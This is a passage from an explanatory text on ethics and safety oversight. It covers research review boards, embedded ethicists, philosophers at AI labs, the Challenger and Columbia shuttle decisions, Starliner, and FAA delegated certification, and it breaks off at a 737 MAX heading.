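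Facebook had no legal duty to ask a review board. Relias Media's *Special Report* explained that the federal rules did not apply because Facebook had no federal research funding and was not seeking approval for a drug or device. Two of the researchers were at Cornell University, which did have to follow the rules, and experts disagreed about whether their involvement should have led to a full review. Facebook could experiment on more than half a million people without the approval that the pump company would have needed to experiment on 60.

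That October, Facebook's chief technology officer announced an internal review process in *Research at Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2014). Studies of particular groups or of deeply personal matters such as emotions would get extra review before they began, as would work with academics. A panel of senior researchers and staff from engineering, legal, privacy and policy would do the reviews. Schroepfer did not mention any members from outside the company or say whether the panel could stop a project that executives wanted.

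The outcry over Facebook's experiment may have made companies more secretive. *Emotional Contagion*, a textbook account in *Bit by Bit*, reports the worry that companies kept running such experiments but stopped talking about them. Facebook was criticized because it published its results, and a company that keeps quiet avoids both the criticism and the review.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

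Most AI research at universities also goes unreviewed by the boards, because it involves algorithms or existing data rather than experiments on people. When a board does review a study, the Common Rule bars it from considering the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". For example, a board could protect the volunteers who test a surveillance tool, but would have no authority to consider the people a government might later use it on.

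In 2020 Stanford University began to fill this gap with its Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which uses grant money as leverage. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the process, which they helped to design:

1. Researchers who want a grant from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI submit a short statement on how their project could harm society, and what they will do about it.
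2. The institute picks the proposals it wants to fund and sends them to the ESR.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal. The panel includes people from fields such as computer science, philosophy, medicine and sociology.
4. The panel passes low-risk projects with comments, and asks the others to respond or change their plans.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the institute releases the money once the process is complete.

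Researchers can't skip the ESR, but the institute makes the final decision and could fund a project against the panel's advice.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. One large project was developing AI tutors, and the panel worried that they might replace teachers or concentrate on the students who were easiest to keep enrolled. The researchers committed to designing for classrooms with a teacher present and to testing the system with diverse groups of students.

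Of the small-grant researchers surveyed, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. In interviews with 16 researchers, four named something concrete they had changed, including one engineer who was considering redesigning a smart-buildings project around privacy. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work. Five reported no change, and one said the comments came too late because the team had already collected its data.

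These are self-reports from a small group, some of whom had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, and there was no comparison group. Still, four specific changes are more persuasive than the 58%. In 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel also raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned.

Stanford HAI (2024), which awards the grants, reports that the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024. One team was building software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel pressed for stronger safeguards. The researchers later came back for more advice, which led the ESR to develop guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

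The requirement was still in force in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* asks for a one-page statement and lists the ESR's recommendations among the selection criteria. The grants are worth up to $75,000 each. Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026) reported that 272 teams competed for 29 of them in the previous round. That gives the panel leverage over academics who need the money, but not over companies or researchers with other funding.

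### Ethics review at AI conferences

AI conferences have a different kind of leverage, because publishing at a leading one can make a researcher's career. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. It also added an ethics review to its peer review, as Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) note in *AI Ethics Statements*.

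The separate statement lasted a year before the next organisers replaced it with a checklist that also covers matters such as reproducibility, as Ashurst and colleagues describe. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) summarises evidence that many researchers wrote very little or left the statement out, and that those who wrote one often stressed the benefits of their work.

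The checklist is still compulsory. Reviewers can also flag a paper for ethics review, but the ethics reviewers only advise (NeurIPS, 2026). The main reviewers and programme chairs decide what to publish, and they reject a paper on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation.

Another leading conference, ICLR, publishes its reviews even for rejected papers, which makes it possible to see what researchers do after a flag. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 1,857 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or whose authors had withdrawn them. They traced 446 of these to later versions and compared the two:

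| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers |
|---|---:|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

Only 17% had changed the research itself, for example by removing information that identified people or adding a safety evaluation. Nishi and colleagues read 25 cases more closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise the paper's score, then left those concessions out of the next version. One author they interviewed said peer review was "really about an editorial process".

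The 17% could be too high as a measure of the flags' influence, because some authors may have changed their methods for other reasons. It could also be too low, because the study could not count projects that researchers abandoned after a flag. The study also left out accepted papers, whose authors may have had to make changes before publication.

Timing probably explains much of the difference from Stanford. By the time a conference reviewer sees a paper, the researchers have usually collected the data and run the experiments, so changing a paragraph is much easier than changing the study. Nishi and colleagues recommend that conferences review ethics before researchers submit a full paper, and require authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit. Currently, authors can take a rejected paper to another conference, whose reviewers may never learn that anyone objected.

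## Ethicists working inside laboratories

An embedded ethicist is an ethicist or social scientist who works alongside a technical team day to day. Stanford's panel sees a research plan before the work starts, and a conference reviewer sees the paper after it ends. The embedded ethicist is there in between, while researchers are still choosing their materials and methods. She usually can't stop anything, so her influence depends on researchers telling her what they are doing and taking her questions seriously.

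### The Human Genome Project's ethics programme

In 1988 James Watson, the biologist who led the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that the project would spend some of its money on studying its social effects. The programme on ethical, legal and social implications, known as ELSI, began in 1990. The NIH and the Department of Energy gave it between 3% and 5% of their genome budgets, which was far more money than bioethicists were used to.

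ELSI funded hundreds of studies, conferences and teaching projects on topics such as genetic testing, privacy and discrimination. Its research informed the long debate that led Congress to ban genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers in 2008. But critics complained that the programme studied genomics without influencing it. Most of its scholars worked in universities, away from the sequencing laboratories, and wrote for one another. They had no authority over the science, and a genome scientist could work for years without reading their research.

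The complaint is mostly fair, though ethical concerns did change the project at least once. In 1996 the two agencies told the sequencing laboratories to switch to DNA from donors who had given proper consent and whom the laboratories could not identify, because some of the DNA already in use did not meet that standard. The laboratories had to comply because the agencies funded them, whereas a published study could not have forced them to switch.

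In a 2003 law on nanotechnology, Congress called for attention to societal concerns within the research itself. Erik Fisher, a policy scholar at the University of Colorado, set out to test whether that was possible.

### Midstream modulation

Fisher called his method midstream modulation. "Midstream" refers to laboratory work, which comes after decisions about funding and before decisions about use and regulation. "Modulation" means small adjustments to the direction of that work.

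Fisher spent nearly three years in a nanoscale engineering laboratory as its "embedded humanist". For 12 weeks of that time, he met three graduate engineers regularly to discuss decisions they were making. He broke each decision into four parts, which at the insulin pump company might look like this:

1. **The opportunity.** The old software has faults, and the engineers could replace it automatically.
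2. **The considerations.** Patients put off updates, the launch is six weeks away, and the company's servers are least busy at 3 a.m.
3. **The alternatives.** The pump could update at breakfast, or only after the patient presses a button.
4. **The possible outcomes.** More patients get the new software, but a pump might stall while its owner is asleep.

The interviewer asks about each part from a technical and a social point of view. He does not tell the engineer what to choose, and he comes back the following week to ask about the next decision.

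Fisher theorises that researchers then move through three stages. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, a later study that used his method, defines the first, *de facto* modulation, as social factors influencing the work without anyone recognising it. In the second, *reflexive* modulation, the researcher notices this influence. In the third, *deliberate* modulation, she uses what she has noticed to change what she does. The pump engineer might begin by treating 3 a.m. as the obvious time for an update, then realise that she chose it to suit the servers, and finally move it to a time that suits patients.

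### What the studies found

Fisher used money from the US National Science Foundation to expand the method into a project called Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR). Ten doctoral students each joined two comparable laboratories in different places. *STIR*, the project's annual report to the foundation (Fisher and Guston, 2012), describes a common pattern in which researchers begin by denying that they make decisions. One laboratory director told Shannon Conley, a political scientist, "We don't really make decisions around here." A researcher in the same study later exclaimed at the end of an exercise, "I guess this really is a decision!"

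Daan Schuurbiers worked in two biological laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States. He distinguished first-order reflection, in which researchers think about how to do their work well within its existing aims, from second-order reflection, in which they question the values behind those aims. He found both kinds in the laboratories. According to Fisher and Guston, some researchers recognised that their stated views about the role of science in society were inconsistent, and one suggested adding such conversations to every PhD project.

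All of these are changes in what people noticed or said. A researcher who can describe the social side of her experiment may still run it as before. Fisher has also said that some laboratories improved their research practices, but he described this as a correlation with the ethicist's presence. Laboratories often change their experiments, so a change during a 12-week visit is weak evidence that the visit caused it.

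*Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012) lets readers follow particular decisions. Flipse joined a team at DSM, a Dutch multinational with more than 22,000 employees. The team was engineering a microbe to make a product from renewable materials instead of oil. He interviewed five researchers before and after ten weekly sessions, mostly between October 2009 and February 2010. Because DSM was a company, he added an economic point of view to Fisher's technical and social ones.

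One decision that changed was whether the team's lead geneticist could present at a conference. He had planned to show a poster, but the business department cancelled it to avoid revealing the technology. In his fourth session with Flipse, he complained that DSM claimed to favour open innovation, and resolved to lobby for permission to present the following year. By the last interview he had permission to speak at a conference. His main argument had shifted from the interests of science to DSM's need to convince the market that its process was greener than a competing one.

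The conversations may well have helped the geneticist find that argument. But Flipse had also discussed the matter with the executives and the team leader, so we can't credit the permission to the geneticist's reflection alone. The ethical gain was also fairly modest, since the company had agreed only to advertise its green process.

Another researcher, who was responsible for purifying the product, wanted management to accept a particular machine. He realised that scientific data would not be enough to persuade them, so he decided to collect information on how different production scenarios would perform, including their sustainability. He still wanted the same machine, but this changed the evidence DSM would have when it chose its equipment, which is closer to a design decision than a conference talk is.

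The other three changes that Flipse and colleagues highlight are similar. The lead researcher on fermentation organised a symposium on communicating results, a computer modeller looked for better arguments for his preferred method, and the head of quality control concluded that an independent organisation should check the team's environmental calculations. None of the five changes altered the microbe or the production process.

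Even the evidence on reflection is weaker than it first appears. Before the sessions, the geneticist said he had not met any ethical issues at work in the past year. Afterwards he readily named objections to genetic engineering, but he had spent ten sessions discussing such things with the interviewer, so he may only have learned what kind of answer the interviewer wanted. The purification researcher mentioned making a "green" product both before and after the sessions, because he was already working on the project's environmental assessment. The head of quality control still said afterwards that he hadn't come across many ethical issues, although he now mentioned ecological ones.

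Flipse was the embedded humanist, the interviewer and the first author of the article. Fisher published his original study with Roop Mahajan, the director of the laboratory he had studied. The STIR students documented the effects of their own visits. None of this implies dishonesty, and someone present will notice things that an outsider would miss. But all of them had reason to hope the method worked. A better test would assign embedded ethicists to some teams and not others, then have engineers compare the designs without knowing which teams had an ethicist.

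The researchers at DSM liked the sessions. Four of the five had expected them to be an extra task, but all five later considered them part of their job. One said they helped him do his other tasks more efficiently. Such approval could affect whether a company keeps an embedded ethicist, but it is little evidence of whether she would change its products. Flipse and colleagues suggest linking social and ethical aspects to the performance measures a company uses for innovation, which would at least give researchers a reason to keep considering those aspects after the ethicist has left.

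### The breakdown at SynBERC

The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center, or SynBERC, opened in 2006 with funding from the National Science Foundation. Its biologists and engineers, led from Berkeley by Jay Keasling, wanted to make living cells easier to design by building them from standard parts. A group within the centre called Human Practices dealt with ethical and social issues. Paul Rabinow, a Berkeley anthropologist, ran it with Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at MIT.

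Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett wanted to work with the biologists from the start on what the research was for and how it might contribute to human flourishing. They did not want to repeat ELSI, in which scientists did the science and ethicists studied its consequences afterwards. Asking biologists to reconsider the purpose of their field was a much larger request than Fisher's, which was for engineers to explain decisions they were already making.

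The centre and its funder expected help of a more practical kind, with safety and security and with explaining synthetic biology to the public. Relations deteriorated, and around 2010 and 2011 Rabinow lost the leadership of Human Practices to Drew Endy, one of the centre's bioengineers.

Rabinow and Bennett blamed indifference and unequal power. They said the biologists were happy to have an ethics group but felt no need to change anything because of it, and that the biologists' careers did not depend on working with anthropologists. Rabinow also said publicly that the centre had not taken the danger of deliberate misuse seriously enough. The centre complained that his group had produced difficult theory when it was supposed to produce something laboratories could use, such as safety guidance.

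It may be true both that Rabinow's group was hard to work with and that the biologists had no reason to try. Whoever was more at fault, only the ethicists needed the other group's cooperation to do their work. Replacing an anthropologist with a bioengineer probably made cooperation easier, but it also gave the job of questioning the field to one of its leading advocates.

### Trust and dependence

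People must trust an embedded ethicist before they will tell her anything useful. Fisher has said that people in laboratories called his students "spies", "the politician" and "the psychoanalyst" when they arrived. Conley won over the members of a genetics laboratory by learning to copy DNA well enough to help with experiments. Christine Luk, who studied physics laboratories in the US and China, took a graduate physics course taught by the director of one of them. The purification researcher at DSM told Flipse that a complete outsider could not have contributed in the same way.

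This access is the best argument for the method. The pump company's reviewer learned about the two stalled pumps because someone sent her the test results. An ethicist who sat with the engineers might hear about them at lunch the day they stalled, months before any formal review, when adding a button would cost almost nothing.

But an ethicist can come to depend on the trust of the people she works with. Engineers may stop inviting her to meetings if she objects too often, and the company may not let her back in if she publishes what she saw. DSM assigned Flipse the five researchers he would study, although they could opt out, and a confidentiality agreement covered the technical details. Such conditions are reasonable for a company with trade secrets, but they make it harder for outsiders to check what happened. The ethicist may also come to like her colleagues, see the project as they do,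 and stop noticing what she came to question.

A group at the Technical University of Munich, including the medical ethicist Alena Buyx, has written about a much longer stay of more than four years in a robotics project. The group recommends that ethicists join a technical team at the start and meet with it regularly throughout development. A longer stay helps ethicists notice problems that a 12-week visitor would probably miss. For example, research from Munich on robots for older people found that engineers' own ideas about health care influenced both the design and how they involved future users.

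Four years is also long enough for an ethicist to become one of the team. As in Fisher's and Flipse's accounts, the embedded researchers in Munich are describing their own work, and the longer period makes it even harder to say what the engineers would have built without them.

An embedded ethicist would depend less on the team if she had outside funding, a right to publish, or a right to take serious concerns to someone with authority over the project. But the engineers would then have more reason to be careful about what they tell her. A company could instead have one person help engineers think through their choices and give another the power to refuse approval. The engineers would still need to know which conversations the first person would repeat to the second.

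### Philosophers at AI labs

AI labs have gone further than DSM and made philosophers permanent employees. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) listed four at Anthropic, including Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and five at Google DeepMind, including Iason Gabriel and Arianna Manzini. Their jobs vary widely. Gabriel and Manzini led a long 2024 report on the ethics of AI assistants. That work is closer to ELSI's scholarship than to Fisher's interviews, and even an excellent report of this kind may not change the product.

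Askell has a more direct influence. She leads the team that shapes the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Valentine, 2026), she describes the work as mostly teaching models "what it is to be good". She and Carlsmith led the writing of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document of more than 20,000 words about how Claude should behave, which Anthropic published in January 2026. According to its preface, the document plays a crucial role in training.

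Askell explained how Anthropic uses its constitution in training in an interview on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law and policy (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). Some of the training teaches the model what the constitution contains. In another part, the model produces conversations to which the constitution might apply, reads the full text and reasons about what it should do. Anthropic can then train the model on the results. The constitution also helps to set the rewards in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores. A model compares several possible responses and judges which fits the constitution best, and that judgement becomes the score.

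At DSM, a philosophical conversation could affect the product only if a researcher remembered it and acted on it. Anthropic uses what its philosophers write in the process that produces the model, so their writing very likely has some effect on Claude's behaviour. The web version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but also that the behaviour might not always live up to it.

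The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the evidence comes from the company and the authors. To measure it, someone would have to train two models identically except for the document and compare their behaviour. Even that would measure the influence of the document and not of the philosophers, since engineers would presumably have written some instructions without them. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

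Askell told Rozenshtein and Frazier that she consults teams across the company and that many decisions come up to her. If a decision seems to be above her, she asks more senior people to confirm it. Anthropic's research page *Alignment* lists developing the ideal persona for Claude among the Alignment team's tasks. So Askell has authority over part of the product, but she works within the company's normal chain of command, and her superiors can overrule her.

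Publication limits what ethicists inside a laboratory can do quietly. Askell said that she could not decide that a passage of Claude's constitution was wrong and secretly train against it. She would have to change the text, and Anthropic would release the new version with the model. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposes a stronger promise. Anthropic would always consult Askell and the latest version of its Claude Opus model about changes, and would say so publicly if it overrode either of them. Anthropic could still make the change, but outsiders would know if its own philosopher had objected.

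In much of her work, Askell is helping to build the model rather than examining somebody else's work, so strictly speaking it is not ethical oversight. This role gives her more influence over the design than most reviewers have. It also means that someone else has to check her part of the design, just as a structural engineer needs someone to check her calculations.

Chloé Bakalar, previously Meta's chief ethicist, became OpenAI's head of ethics in August 2025 and left in July 2026. *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026) cites an August 2026 Financial Times report that she had worked on ethical approaches to model development, how people interact with AI, and the debate about machine consciousness. An unnamed person familiar with her role said she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that it had no plans to replace her directly. The Irish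 Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) described her departure as one of several high-profile exits in recent weeks as safety concerns mounted.

OpenAI thanked Bakalar and said that AI ethics does not belong to one person or team, because several research teams consider it while they build models. Fisher would probably agree with the principle, since he wanted scientists to think about the social side of their work themselves instead of leaving it to specialists. But his method needed a person whose job was to ask them about it every week. Engineers with a launch date are unlikely to question themselves that regularly. If ethics is everyone's job, outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether anyone is doing it.

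It is also unclear how much OpenAI lost. Ramesh lists the subjects Bakalar worked on but doesn't identify any decision about a model that she changed. She may have influenced several in private, or the company may have given her little chance to. According to Moneywise, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company consulted "hundreds of moral philosophers" on the rules for ChatGPT. That gives a company a wide range of opinions, but those philosophers won't hear about a change of plan the week before a release, as a colleague in the office would.

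## Safety authorities inside engineering organisations: NASA and Boeing

An embedded ethicist can usually do little more than ask questions. Organisations that build dangerous machines also employ people to certify that the machines are safe, and these people often have the formal authority to refuse. But they work for the organisation they check, or for one of its contractors. This kind of internal oversight failed before the loss of two space shuttles and two Boeing airliners.

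### The Challenger teleconference

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. At ignition, hot gas pushed the first ring into the gap while the same pressure bent the joint open. The first ring had to seal in a fraction of a second, because the joint might soon open too far for the second ring to work. Cold rubber is stiff and moves slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

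On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the Florida launch site could fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The coldest previous launch had been a year earlier, with the seals at 53°F (12°C). Boisjoly recalled in *Telecon Meeting* that he had inspected that flight's hardware and found that a lot of hot gas had blown past the first ring. He and his colleagues asked for a delay.

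The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the call that followed. It began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time and linked Thiokol with NASA's Kennedy Space Center in Florida and its Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Boisjoly explained that cold would slow the seals. NASA staff asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more, leaving grease "jet black" along a longer stretch of the joint. Robert Lund, the engineering vice-president, then presented the recommendation not to launch with the seals below 53°F.

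Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, rejected the reasoning. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints, and he objected to Thiokol inventing one on the eve of a launch. He said such a limit might force NASA to wait until April. He also cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a scaled device rather than a real joint. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

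Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without asking the engineers to vote.

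At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Its managers reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not. The second reason was especially weak, because NASA had classed the joint since 1982 as having no reliable back-up. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the call spoke.

The senior officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument. Mulloy believed that it was a matter for his own level and that Thiokol had resolved it. The next morning *Challenger* took off in air 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than at any earlier launch. A joint in the right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

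The engineers had a stronger case than they presented. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights, and seven had heat damage to the seals in these joints. All four flights with joints colder than 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* cites the statistician Edward Tufte's argument that showing the results from every flight might have changed the decision. Boisjoly and three co-authors later objected that the engineers did not have all the temperatures that night. Even so, the argument over the 75°F flight would probably have changed if someone had asked about the flights with no damage.

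### Who had to prove what

Normally, a contractor had to convince NASA that its hardware was ready to fly. Lund told the Presidential Commission that this time Thiokol found itself trying to prove that the booster would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He realised only days later that the roles had switched.

Who has the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, because uncertainty counts against whoever has to prove their case. Suppose an insulin pump company wants to update its pumps overnight, and two of its 400 test pumps have stalled. If managers ask the engineers to show that the updates are safe, the engineers have to explain the stalls, and the updates wait if they can't. If managers instead ask a reviewer to show that the updates are dangerous, she has to prove that a pump will stall while a patient is asleep. The same two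 stalls may not be enough to prove that, in which case the company ships the updates.

Critical questions are part of a good review, and the engineers' charts deserved some, but NASA's managers did not ask for equally strong evidence that the seals would work at 26°F, the temperature forecast for launch time. Nobody at NASA announced this as a new rule. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Lund and Mason remembered the managers' discussion as calm and rational. The commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

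### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years on the records and interviews for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules under pressure to launch. The mistake had built up over several years through what she called the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat an anomaly as normal after seeing it repeatedly without disaster.

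At NASA the process went roughly like this:

1. A booster came back with damage that the design did not allow for.
2. Engineers and managers formally recognised it as a problem.
3. They analysed it and found a reason to think that the seals still had a safety margin.
4. They officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again.
5. The next time similar damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, and no longer with the original design.

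The commission's evidence fits this account well. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, testified that the booster project had stopped classing seal erosion as an anomaly, so it no longer appeared in the log where he would have seen it. In 1985 Mulloy placed a formal restriction on launches because of the seals, then waived it for six flights in a row before *Challenger*. He had the authority to do this, and an inspector looking for violations would have found his paperwork in order.

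Critics object that this account is too kind to the managers, who chose to overrule their engineers and can't blame that choice entirely on the culture. Several Thiokol engineers never came to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that a seal failure could cause a catastrophe with loss of life, and the company had engineers working on a fix. On the night of the teleconference, every engineer who gave an opinion opposed the launch.

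Each explanation is probably right about a different period. Vaughan's explains much better why NASA kept flying with damaged seals until 1986. It is less convincing about the last two hours, when the managers faced an explicit warning and, contrary to their usual practice, made the engineers prove the danger.

### Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* and struck its left wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without serious harm, and managers now saw it as a maintenance problem. The strike looked unusually large on film, so engineers wanted images of the wing from military satellites or telescopes.

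The accident board counted three separate requests for images by NASA staff and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, Spaceflight Now reported. The requests went through informal channels. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked who had a formal requirement for the images and found nobody who did, and the request to the Defense Department was cancelled. The engineers could not get images without first showing that the damage was serious, which they needed the images to do. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email saying the refusal bordered on irresponsible. He never sent it because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

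The foam had made a hole in the wing. When *Columbia* re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got in through the hole, and all seven astronauts died. Images might not have saved them. The investigators thought another shuttle could have rescued the crew only if NASA had recognised the damage early, and that even then it would have been difficult.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) put as much emphasis on NASA's organisation as on the foam strike. NASA had set up a new safety office at its headquarters after *Challenger*, so the board expected to find a vigorous safety organisation. It found that much of the safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money, and that the headquarters office had little authority over the programme. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but contributed almost nothing. The board concluded that NASA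 had never fixed the institutional causes of the *Challenger* accident.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, an engineering office that would set safety requirements and decide when to waive them. According to NASA, the board wanted this office to have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, in a report by Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." In 1985, Mulloy had been responsible for both safety requirements and schedule, and could restrict launches because of the seals and then waive the restriction to keep his project on schedule.

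### What NASA built

In 2005, NASA first gave the authority to its chief engineer in Washington, who appointed senior engineers to make decisions about particular systems. The next year, it moved most of this work to the engineering departments at its field centres. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. They are funded from outside the programmes they check. A specialist who disagrees with a programme manager can appeal through a separate chain of command, up to NASA's administrator.

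The shuttle returned to flight in July 2005. According to BTW Media, an independent group judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations required before the flight. The fuel tank then shed another large piece of foam, and NASA paused flights again.

The new arrangement faced a serious test before the next launch, in 2006. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against flying because foam might still come off one part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Unlike in 1986, the objection reached the person in charge, who made the decision openly and had to explain it. The shuttle landed safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right, just as safe landings before 1986 had not proved that the seals were sound.

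### The Starliner decision

In June 2024 Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew to the space station in Starliner, a new capsule that Boeing had built for NASA. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule could not move forward for a time. Four thrusters recovered and Starliner docked, but engineers had to decide whether it could safely bring the astronauts home.

Tests suggested that when Starliner's thrusters got hot, a Teflon part swelled and blocked their fuel. Nobody could predict how much use the thrusters could withstand on the way down. Boeing maintained that the astronauts could return safely in Starliner, according to Michigan Public (2024). On 24 August 2024, NASA's leaders decided to bring it back empty, and it landed two weeks later. The astronauts, whose mission was supposed to last eight days, came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

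At the time this looked like a success for the reforms. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) quotes Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, saying he was "hyper-focused" on combating organizational silence, meaning employees' failure to speak up about problems. Officials said the decision was unanimous. Steve Stich, who managed the programme, said he wouldn't call the discussions "a yelling screaming kind of meeting". The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts that Congress established, said in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that open reprisal for raising a safety concern at NASA was exceedingly unlikely.

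A later investigation report, which NASA released in February 2026, was less flattering. It drew on 66 interviews, and The Space Review's *We failed them* describes its findings. "There was yelling in meetings," one interviewee said. Some people thought that optimistic managers at NASA and Boeing were lobbying for the capsule, and that this discouraged dissent. Some also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The burden of proof had started to shift in the same way before the *Challenger* disaster 38 years earlier.

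The investigation traced the problems to well before the flight. NASA had supervised Boeing's design too loosely to understand the capsule it was accepting, and Boeing's engineering had let the thrusters run hotter than they had been tested for. Aerospace America reports that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts sometimes overrode technical concerns. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights, yet NASA accepted the risk for the crewed one. This resembles the normalization that Vaughan described, although Starliner had flown only twice before.

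The safety panel criticised how long NASA took to settle who was in charge. In *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, panel member Charlie Precourt says that NASA should have formally declared a mishap or a close call soon after docking. A declaration would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation. Without one, many staff thought their only task was to find a way to bring the crew home in Starliner. NASA (2026) has since classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of what could have happened.

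NASA made a cautious decision even though some of the discussions were badly run. The reforms may deserve part of the credit, since the objections reached officials above the programme. But those officials had advantages that the managers in 1986 did not: eleven weeks instead of one evening, a crew that could wait safely on the station for another spacecraft, and the authority to rule out Starliner without Boeing's agreement. It is hard to know what they would have decided if the astronauts had been running out of air.

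Starliner's safe landing doesn't settle whether it should have carried the crew. Another thruster, in the crew capsule itself, failed on the way down, leaving only one to control the capsule in that direction. If that one had failed too, anyone on board would have died.

Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* reports that by June 2026 NASA had clarified who is responsible for what during missions, and both organisations had changed some of their leaders. Starliner still had no date for its next flight. According to NASA, the safety panel's report on 2025 also lists technical authority among the pressures on the agency. An independent authority needs engineers who know enough to disagree with a contractor, and the panel warned that budget cuts would leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960, according to SpaceQ.

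### How manufacturers approve their own aircraft

Airliners have an outside regulator as well as internal safety staff, but much of the regulator's work happens inside the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft. It therefore uses delegated certification, in which the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on the FAA's behalf. For Boeing, the process works like this:

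1. Boeing draws up plans for showing that each part of the aircraft meets the safety rules.
2. The FAA decides which plans to check itself and which to delegate.
3. Boeing's engineers carry out the tests and calculations.
4. For delegated work, a Boeing employee with FAA authority reviews the results and approves or rejects them.
5. The FAA certifies the whole design.

Before a 2005 rule change, the FAA individually appointed many of the manufacturers' employees who did certification work on its behalf, and they dealt with the agency directly. Under the newer system, the FAA authorised the company, which then chose and managed these employees. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw their work.

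Delegating approvals to Boeing's engineers makes sense because they know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and it lets the regulator concentrate on new or risky features. But the company that wants a design approved also pays and promotes the employee who approves it. A licensed engineer who seals drawings for her employer has the same conflict of interest, though she also risks losing her personal licence.

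### The 737 MAX

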